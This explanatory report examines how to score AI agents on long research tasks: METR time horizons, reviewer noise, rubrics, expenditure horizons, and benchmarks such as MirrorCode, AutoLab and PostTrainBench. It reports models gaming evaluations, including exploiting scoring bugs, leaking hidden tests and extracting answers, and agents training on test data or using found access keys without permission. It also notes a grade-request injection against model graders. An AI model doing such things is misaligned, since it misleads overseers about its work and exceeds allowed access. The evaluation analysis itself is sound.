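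METR used the 68% to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's corrected score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. The exact horizons are uncertain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large gap between them reliable.

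The maintainers' complaints ranged from untidy code to changes that broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after a review, as human developers normally can, so METR does not claim that they could not produce acceptable work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The comparison shows only that the test score overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use.

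Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail. In METR's follow-up, maintainers reviewed a small number of changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems, but METR had not picked those changes at random.

The data-filtering task avoids this fault because any filter that saves tokens gets credit. But it shares the other weakness, since a filter that saves 20% may be too slow or too badly written for any research team to use, and the token count would be the same.

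### Partial credit for a failed project

A rubric can cover what a single number leaves out, such as whether the experiments were fair and the report explains them. It can also give partial credit to a project that fails overall. For the data-filtering task, evaluators might award points as follows:

| Requirement (invented) | Points | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the results of the published filters | 20 | 20 | 0 |
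| Submits a filter that runs within the time limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compares ideas in controlled experiments | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Saves at least 15% of tokens | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Explains the results in a clear report | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **50** |

B worked carefully but produced a filter worse than one in the starting materials. F kept poor notes and skipped the controlled comparisons, but found a filter better than the hidden one. The rubric scores B higher because it adds up points for work that is valuable mainly as a step towards a good filter. PaperBench's weighted average has the same weakness, since a participant can earn most of the points for a paper's code without reproducing its main result. This kind of scoring would particularly favour agents, because they produce code and reports quickly.

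Evaluators could require success on every item, as METR did in 2025 with its five yes-or-no questions about each piece of code. But then a missing page of documentation counts as much as a program that does not work. A milder rule would cap the total at 30 points unless the filter beats the best published one. B would drop to 30 and F would keep 50. Evaluators could also publish the points for each requirement without adding them up. Readers would then see where attempts lose points, and a tidy report could not make up for a useless filter.

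Partial credit on a fixed measure has a similar problem if the scale starts in the wrong place. With 0 for no saving and 1 for the hidden filter's 30%, the best published filter earns 0.40 for almost no work. If the scale starts at the published filter's 12% instead, a saving of *s* percent scores

score = (s − 12) / (30 − 12)

C then gets 0.22, D 0.39, E 0.67 and F slightly more than 1, while A and B get nothing. METR made a similar choice in its NanoGPT speedrun experiment. According to The Decoder, the six AI models METR tested started from the contest's 78th record, a highly optimised program, so they could not earn credit for the 77 earlier improvements.

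Graders may also agree more easily on progress than on acceptance. The maintainers in METR's follow-up rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, yet on average they rated those changes 90% of the way to acceptable. Even when METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

### Two committees, the same papers

Some research can't be scored with a computed measure or an obvious list of requirements, so an expert has to judge its quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent such judgments are by having two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected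 in a second round of reviewing.

The committees agreed on three-quarters of decisions, but most of that agreement would occur by chance. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25. Each has then accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its choices. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree about 37 or 38. The actual committees were therefore only about a third of the way from random choice to full agreement.

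Evaluators could probably arrange better reviewing for a benchmark than conferences provide. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to check every line of a paper, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that many reviewers are inexperienced or work on other subjects. An expert who spends two days on a submission should do better. But the maintainers in METR's follow-up were reviewing code for their own projects, and the human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines. A report on two weeks of research leaves far more room for disagreement.

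More reviewers help if their opinions are independent. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective, averaging three reviewers reduces the subjective share to a quarter. Three reviewers would cost $7,200 per submission at $2,400 each, which is 60% of what the evaluators pay a person to do the task. Averaging would not remove a bias that all three share, such as a preference for methods they already know. A paper's authors can judge an answer to their research question in more depth, but may favour the approach they took.

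Noisy reviews are especially misleading when a developer can choose which results to publish. If a conference accepts a certain kind of weak paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI-generated papers are cheap to produce and that developers need not disclose rejections. Evaluators should fix the number of submissions in advance and report every verdict.

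### Language models as graders

Grading reports with a language model instead of experts would cost almost nothing, and some benchmarks already do it. In MLR-Bench, for example, models apply rubrics to AI-generated research on 201 topics. The evidence from 2026 on how well models grade such work is limited and mixed.

Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of their papers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, and human experts later rejected both papers. The AI reviews also identified many of the faults that the experts found. This is encouraging, but both papers were clearly poor, and a model that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good work, which a benchmark's grader must also do.

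Models have done worse at scoring arguments, where there is no experiment to check. Kinniment and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America. METR (2026) had also included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Grading arguments and grading experiments are different tasks, but both involve deciding whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

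Before relying on a model to grade reports, evaluators can test it on their own task. In the example, two experts and the model would each grade the six human reports without seeing the measured savings. The evaluators would then add altered copies, such as F's report with a conclusion that its results do not support. If the model gives the altered copy the same grade as the original, it is grading the writing. They should also check whether adding a request for a high grade to a report raises its score, because an agent that learns who grades its work might include one.

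### What to do with an agent that cheats

All of these methods assume that the agent did the work. In its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR reported that recent models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR noted that the models did not seem to have misunderstood the tasks, because when asked, they could explain that this was not what the user wanted.

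A year later, cheating made one model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as any attempt to raise a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

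| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The agent would not have succeeded honestly |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The agent would have done as well in those runs as in the honest ones |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Finding the loophole is as good as doing the task |

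METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how much usable work an agent delivers, since someone who needs the work done can't use an answer the agent got by cheating. But it may underestimate what the agent can do, because the agent may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly.

Leaving out runs in which an agent cheated can make it look more capable than it is, because it may cheat mostly on tasks that it cannot otherwise complete. In this case, the rule also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

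Counting cheating runs as successes is hard to defend as a measure of research ability, but it can provide an upper limit. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators drop the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluators caught every case, the agent's success rate without cheating would have been between 30% and 70%. Any cheating they missed counts as success under all three rules.

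METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Cheating rates may also depend on how the prompts and task instructions are worded, so different wording might have given the same model a different horizon.

For week-long tasks, evaluators should score cheating runs as failures in the main result, and also publish the number of such runs and the result under each alternative scoring rule. Sometimes they can also recover part of the missing information. Suppose an agent in the data-filtering task finds a leftover file that lists the websites in the secret test text. It keeps pages that resemble them and saves 22%. The evaluators can test the same filter on text from new websites, and if the saving falls to 13%, they can fail the filter without having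 to decide whether the agent meant to cheat. But to learn what the agent could have found in the time it spent on the shortcut, they would have to delete the file and run the whole attempt again, at a cost of up to $17,760 for model use and GPUs.

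## Comparing agents with people: reliability and uncertainty

An agent's reliability is how often repeated attempts at the same task succeed. Suppose ten honest runs of one agent on the invented data-filtering task save 0, 2, 4, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18 and 19% of the training tokens. The six junior researchers saved 0, 8, 16, 19, 24 and 31%. With the pass mark at 15%, the agent passes seven times out of ten and the people four times out of six. The pass rates are nearly equal, but the agent's best run saves only 19%, compared with 31% for the best researcher. Evaluators who call the agent "as reliable as a junior researcher" therefore have to specify which measure they are comparing.

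### Four ways to be equal

| What evaluators compare | Agent (ten runs) | Junior researchers (six people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% | 67% |
| Typical result (median saving) | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Best result | 19% | 31% |
| Average result for $17,760 | 16.7% (the better of two runs) | 16.3% (one attempt) |

The last row is based on an assumed cost of $7,260 per agent run ($1,500 for model use and $5,760 for GPUs). A person's attempt costs $17,760, which would pay for two agent runs.

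A team that only needs to beat the published filters can use the pass rate. The median doesn't reflect how bad the agent's failures are. Its three failed runs saved 2% on average, which pulls its mean down to 12.7%, compared with 16.3% for the people. The best result matters most to a team looking for a breakthrough. The agent's best result in ten runs was 12 percentage points below participant F's, which was the best of six human attempts.

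How agents compare with people at equal cost depends on the budget. The next table shows the average saving if a company picks agent runs or people at random from these results and keeps the best filter. It excludes the cost of grading.

| Budget | Agent runs | Best saving, agent | People | Best saving, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,760 | 2 | 16.7% | 1 | 16.3% |
| $35,520 | 4 | 18.2% | 2 | 23.2% |
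| $53,280 | 7 | 18.7% | 3 | 26.4% |

The agent's successful runs all save between 16% and 19%, perhaps because it keeps arriving at the same idea. Paying for more runs therefore gains little, whereas hiring more people raises the chance of getting someone like F.

Published cost comparisons can make agents look cheaper than they would be for research. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. Ord had suggested that agents' costs might grow faster than their horizons, which would make the best agents less competitive over time. The 3% covers only the cost of running the model, and research also requires GPUs for experiments. If model use in the example cost 3% of a person's labour, or $360, GPUs would bring the total for a run to $6,120, about a third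 of the cost of a human attempt.

### One success or success every time

Evaluators often run an agent several times and report its best score, which they call best-of-*k* for *k* attempts. This is a fair measure if someone can cheaply tell which attempt was best. It overstates what a user gets if nobody can, and then the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is more useful. If *c* of *n* recorded runs passed, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from *n*, the estimates are

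P(at least one passes) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

P(all pass) = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The agent passed seven of its ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. Only one contains no passes, so the chance of at least one pass is 99%. In 35 of them all three runs pass, so the chance of three passes is 29%. Cubing the 70% pass rate would give 34%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating the pass rate raises its cube by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

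In the data-filtering task, checking a filter costs at most $720 for three training runs, so a company can use the best of three. In the invented 60-hour task about lost accuracy, each run might give a different plausible explanation, and an expert might need days to find out which is right. Three runs would then be of limited use, even if one is correct.

The same formula gives a 20% chance that three of the six junior researchers, chosen at random, would all pass, but that figure describes three different people. Evaluators can't measure one person's reliability by repeating the task, because the person remembers the first attempt. Four passes out of six could come from six people who would each succeed two times out of three, or from four who would always succeed and two who never would. A company that can identify the four reliable people in interviews would much prefer the second group.

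Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline graph requires only 50% success and so does not measure reliable performance. He points out that a model can nearly exhaust METR's tasks at that level and still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He is right that a 50% horizon does not show that a model works dependably. But the junior researchers in the example pass only 67% of the time, so an agent could match them and still fall far short of 95%. A company that wants to stop checking work needs the higher standard from both people and agents.

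### What ten runs and six people can show

Small samples leave a wide range of possible pass rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range when there are few attempts. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the pass rate is 40–89% for the agent and 30–90% for the junior researchers. At the agent's limits, the chance that three runs all pass is between 6% and 71%. When the two intervals are combined, the agent's true pass rate could be anywhere from 35 points below the junior researchers' to 45 points above it.

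Evaluators who report "no significant difference" from these data have not shown that the agent is as good as the people. To show equivalence, they should decide in advance how large a gap would still count as equal. If they want to know the difference to within 10 percentage points, and both pass rates are about 70%, they need about 160 agent runs and 160 people. For one task, the human attempts alone would cost $2.8 million.

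Even the gap between the best results could be due to chance. If the agent and the people were equally good, a person would still have the highest of the 16 results 38% of the time, and people would have both results above 20% one time in eight. The example therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people are more likely to produce an outstanding filter.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

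Evaluators can add agent runs much more easily than human attempts, but extra runs make only the agent's estimate more precise. A hundred runs with 70 passes would narrow the agent's interval to 60–78%, while the people's interval would stay at 30–90%. The result would also still describe only one task.

An agent that filters text well may be poor at finding out why a training method fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all week-long research tasks on average, but its success rates on individual tasks vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With *T* tasks and *R* runs per task, the typical error in its estimated average is

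error = √(0.09/T + 0.16/(TR))

where 0.09 is the variation between tasks and 0.16 the average variation between runs of the same task. Thirty runs can then give very different precision:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 31 points |
| 6 | 5 | 14 points |
| 30 | 1 | 9 points |

With a single task, the error cannot fall below 30 points, however many runs there are. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran each model about eight times on each task. In the invented case, eight runs on each of 30 tasks would reduce the error to 6 points, and one run on each of 240 tasks would reduce it to 3. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability, because a single run cannot show whether an agent succeeds on a task every time or only occasionally.

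New tasks with human baselines are expensive, but comparing agents and people on the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty, because a hard task lowers both scores. Even so, six tasks with full human baselines may be too few to measure the overall gap. Suppose the agent's pass rate differs from the people's by +3 points on data filtering and by −40, +25, −10, +30 and −20 points on five other tasks. The average difference is −2 points, with a 95% interval from −30 to +26. Evaluators could rule out a very large overall gap but not a moderate one. They would learn more from the individual differences, which might show what kind of research the agent is bad at.

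### How uncertain published horizons are

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than a working day to more than a week and a half of work. METR explains that tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

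The intervals do not cover every source of error. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just under 8. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Joel Becker of METR still gave a figure of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 when he spoke to Lee, and a 17% correction would account for the difference from 12.

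Re-estimating models' horizons on a changed set of tasks helps test the intervals. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new horizons generally fell inside the old intervals. This is reassuring, but the test is weak because METR built the new suite by extending the old one.

A comparison between two models' time horizons can be more precise than the estimate of either horizon, because both models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, every strong model looks better, so the error largely cancels when models are compared. It doesn't cancel when evaluators compare agents with junior researchers, who have no METR horizon measured on those tasks.

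### Horizons of about a week

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original graph. At the faster rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year instead of eightfold.

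Agents reached week-long time horizons sooner than some observers expected. In April, Lee calculated that models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027 if horizons doubled every six or seven months.

A rough check gives a rate similar to the reported one. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra seven months later. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, horizons doubled about every four months over that period. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time was only 2.3 months. If it was 66 hours, there was no growth. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR's rate is based on a longer series of models.

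Astra's one-week horizon is probably as uncertain as earlier horizons. A margin of a factor of two either way would put it between 20 and 80 hours. Its accuracy also depends on the estimated human times for the added tasks. If people needed only two-thirds of the time estimated for the new long tasks, Astra's horizon would be 27 hours, and the doubling time since Opus 4.6 would be about six months instead of four.

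Kinniment and colleagues' write-up of the November results includes robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the horizons. They warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If week-long tasks have a flat stretch in difficulty, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found among short tasks, a small improvement in a model could produce a large jump in its horizon.

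METR compares horizons with the work of people new to a project, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an agent is equal to an experienced colleague. Results were also much weaker on METR's November tests of research judgment than on its automatically scored tasks.

### The budget at which people overtake an agent

In the invented data-filtering task, the agent was slightly ahead for the price of one human attempt and well behind for the price of two. METR (2026) proposed a measure of that turning point in July, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and people produce the same improvement. If *A*(*x*) is the improvement the agent makes for *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the improvement people make, the expenditure horizon is the budget *x*\* where

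A(x\*) = H(x\*)

The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The costs can include model use, human labour and computing for experiments. Because the measure uses the size of the improvement instead of a pass mark, evaluators need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

METR explains the turning point by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, just as a picker runs out of apples within reach. A second run starting from the first one's result would not double the gain. If agents' progress no longer slows faster than people's, the two curves don't cross and the measure stops working. METR notes that if this happened throughout leading AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

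METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) reported that four recent records had been credited to AI agents by April 2026. To compare agents with people, METR used its estimate that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour.

The interviews and the AI model's estimates behind that figure agree partly because METR scaled the estimates to match the interviews. The two contributors reported 142 hours for six records that improved the speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The model's original estimates came to about 10 hours for each 1%, and METR multiplied them by 1.58 to get the final figure of about 16. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7.

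The true price may be higher, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking about the contest and discussing it. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but those were small, at about $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

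METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, 32 GPUs and five days to improve the contest's 78th record. The software prompted them to continue, because agents often stop before trying very hard. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

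The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human labour cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. GPT-5.5 ranks ahead at the lowest price, although METR considers the ranking roughly stable. The speed-ups are better established because they do not depend on people remembering how long the work took. They amount to one or two typical human contributions.

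Some of the agents' work was also less useful than the measured speed-ups suggested. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. If METR counted only the acceptable part, their horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250. One rejected idea stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its program, most of them small changes to settings, but it also found a faster way of loading data that the maintainer praised.

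Two features of the test may have held the agents back. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its software used the GPUs inefficiently. But METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress levelled off. The starting program also contained improvements made by AI agents, which left fewer for the tested models to find.

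Prior knowledge could have had the opposite effect. In earlier trials from the 12th record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from later records, so METR did not use those trials as evidence. When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none showed knowledge of them.

For a week-long project, the comparison favours people. At $150 an hour, 40 hours of labour costs $6,000, which should buy a speed-up of about 2.4% at METR's estimated price. Opus 4.8 achieved 1.5% in a run capped at $10,000. The comparison comes from one contest with a highly optimised starting point, and the results are already dated. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

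The experiment also tests only agents working alone. A researcher with an agent might achieve more for the same money than either could separately, but METR cites its own earlier evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help. To find out, evaluators would have to compare researchers working on the same problem with and without an agent. METR thinks this comparison would be difficult to organise but very informative.

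## What agents achieve on weeks-long tasks with an automatic score

The NanoGPT contest is one of several tests in which a program grades an agent's long project. Of four such benchmarks, only MirrorCode has tasks estimated to take a person weeks. In AutoLab, PostTrainBench and ResearchGym, agents get between 2 and 24 hours, and the evaluators compare the result with an expert's existing program, a company's finished model or a published method. These comparisons show how good the agents' work is, but not what a junior researcher would achieve under the same conditions.

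### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI and METR announced MirrorCode in April 2026 and released the full benchmark in June. The agent must reimplement a program so that its version produces exactly the same output as the original. It can run the original but not read its code, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. The 16,000-line program mentioned earlier is gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands.

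The original program's behaviour is the specification. An agent that does not know what gotree prints when a file contains an error can make such a file, run the original and copy its output. It can also run the visible tests as often as it likes. According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. Submissions are scored on a separate system without the original program, so they cannot secretly call it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

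Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at launch, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. An attempt counts as solved only if it passes every test, but failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of them. Clark quotes the authors as reporting at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% on four more. This count is more generous than one model's solve rate because it takes the best run of any model. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

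Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for handling dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect and describes the program as reimplemented, although it does not meet the benchmark's standard for a solved task. Loose use of "reimplemented" may also explain why sources disagree about larger programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, while the authors state in Clark that Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

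Progress has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Costs show no clear trend. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. Newer leaderboard scores are not comparable with those in the original paper, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and has a time limit, while the paper covers all 25 programs and sets no limit.

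Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to complete gotree without AI help, but its project page cites no timed attempts. As a rough check, dividing the program's length by the hours worked gives 200 lines of finished code an hour for two weeks and about 24 for 17 weeks. The first rate looks very fast for someone who also has to work out what the program does, although a new version could be shorter than the original. The estimate supports calling the task weeks-long, but its range is too wide to be of much use for calculating a time horizon. At $150 an hour, the engineer's work would cost between $12,000 and $102,000, so the agent's cost of $251 is at most about 2% of that.

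**This is easier than research.** In the invented data-filtering task, the equivalent would be to give participants the hidden filter as a sealed program. They could test any web page and see at once whether the filter keeps it. They would spend ten days imitating the filter without having to find out which text helps a language model learn.

A manager could also divide much of the work, for example by giving each of several people some of gotree's commands. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's announcement similarly objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with plenty of examples in the models' training data. Clark is more impressed, because the agents learned how an unfamiliar system works only by trying inputs and observing outputs. Researchers need that skill too. But the original program immediately returns the correct output for every input, while experiments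 in AI research rarely give immediate, correct answers.

### AutoLab: improving a program or model within hours

In each of AutoLab's 36 tasks, the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately poor solution. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, ten are puzzles that depend on one key insight, seven involve developing AI models, and four involve CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. Senior researchers and engineers contributed problems from their own work. Xu and colleagues kept some training tasks small so agents would have time for several experiments.

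The human comparison is the reference solution. On tasks where improvements can be very large, such as making a program faster, the score is

score = ½ × log(*b*/*m*) / log(*b*/*r*)

where *b* is the starting program's running time, *r* the reference solution's and *m* the agent's. The score cannot go below 0 or above 1, and matching the reference solution earns 0.5. On tasks with a naturally limited measure, such as accuracy, the scale is linear and matching the reference solution earns 1.

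One two-hour task is to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on an ordinary processor. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got down to 18 milliseconds in about 40 minutes, over 44 rounds of changing the program and measuring its speed, and scored 0.93. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models stopped improving at 50 to 80 milliseconds and scored 0.56 to 0.67.

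The next table gives average scores over three runs per task.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Speeding up software | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Developing AI models | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| CUDA | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| **All 36 tasks** | **0.68** | **0.50** | **0.36** |

Because of the two scales, similar scores in this table can mean different results. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6's average of 0.67 means it did better than the reference solutions, if the 0.5 mark applies. On model development, where many of the measures are probably on the linear scale, its 0.63 would mean it fell short of the human solutions. So despite the nearly equal scores, Opus 4.6 probably beat experts' solutions at making programs faster but not at improving models.

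Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt. Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About a quarter of runs by the 11 models in the main comparison scored zero. The researchers read all 302 of these runs and found that some agents stopped early, never submitted anything, broke a rule, or submitted something that did not work.

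They attribute GPT-5.4's low rank mainly to stopping too soon. However, when they ran 25 of the tasks with a scaffold that instructed agents to keep optimising, GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower than with the standard scaffold, while two weaker models gained 0.13 and 0.20. Weak ideas may have held GPT-5.4 back as well as stopping early, although the scaffolds differed in other ways too.

Newer models have scored higher, but part of the gain may come from a change in the test set-up. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 in the tests by Li and colleagues, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.4 in the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies, and its average rose from 0.50 to 0.652. If the new set-up raised the OpenAI models' scores by the same amount, it would account for about half of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

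### What the record of a run adds to its score

Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into solution framing (setting up an approach), execution (turning the approach into something that works) and feedback control (using results to decide what to keep and what to try next). They measure each by applying fixed rules to the record of the run. These measurements let them trace the almost equal scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to different weaknesses.

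On the attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a fast version of the program but discarded it because it wrongly concluded that the version broke the rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent most of its time on long reasoning between steps and ran out of time with a submission worse than its best version. Xu and colleagues contrast these runs with those of Grok 4.20, which ran the evaluation script only once before it stopped. Automatically saving the best valid version could have helped Qwen and DeepSeek, but not Grok.

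In the invented data-filtering task, two agents might both save 12% of the training tokens. One submits the best published filter without trying anything else. On the fourth day, the other builds a filter that saves 20%, but it drops that filter after one unlucky measurement and submits the published one. Both get the same score, though only the second has shown that it can find a new method. An evaluator who reads the logs would see that the second agent needs to repeat measurements before it abandons an idea.

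Records also let researchers test whether agents learn from experience. Li and colleagues tested this both within a task and across different tasks. A researcher's second project usually benefits from the first, but an agent that starts every task afresh lacks this advantage. Giving the agent old notes does not reliably help, because they can also mislead it.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a small model

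Post-training turns a base model, a language model that can only continue text, into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a particular test. The agent must find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results. AI companies do similar work every day on a far larger scale.

The benchmark compares the agents' results with those of the official assistant versions of the same models, which their developers produced without the ten-hour limit. In the original paper, the best agent averaged 23.2% and the official models averaged 51.1%. Agents were stronger on some narrow targets. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one small model to score 89% on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

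Scores have risen since then. Business Standard's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* lists company-reported results of 37.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34.3% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives separate results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5% before training. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score to 36.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8%.

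| Test | Official version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 84.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 0% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 29.6% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 34.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 76.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.3% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 16.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 58.9% |
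| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 26.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 49.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 28.5% |
| **Weighted average** | **44.8%** | **36.5%** | **30.8%** | **30.3%** |

These agents beat the official version only on function calls and medical conversations. No agent is best at everything. Kimi K3 leads on medical conversations but scores nothing on function calls. Opus 4.8's average here is lower than the company-reported 37.2%, but the two figures may cover different base models and scaffolds.

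The comparison with official models is unfair in both directions. The developers of the official models had more time and computing power, but they had to produce one assistant that could handle many kinds of request, while an agent can focus on a single test.

*PostTrainBench* reports that agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading an existing assistant model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An agent that downloaded the official assistant model would match that model's score in a few minutes. As honest agents approach that score, evaluators will find it harder to spot such downloads from the results alone.

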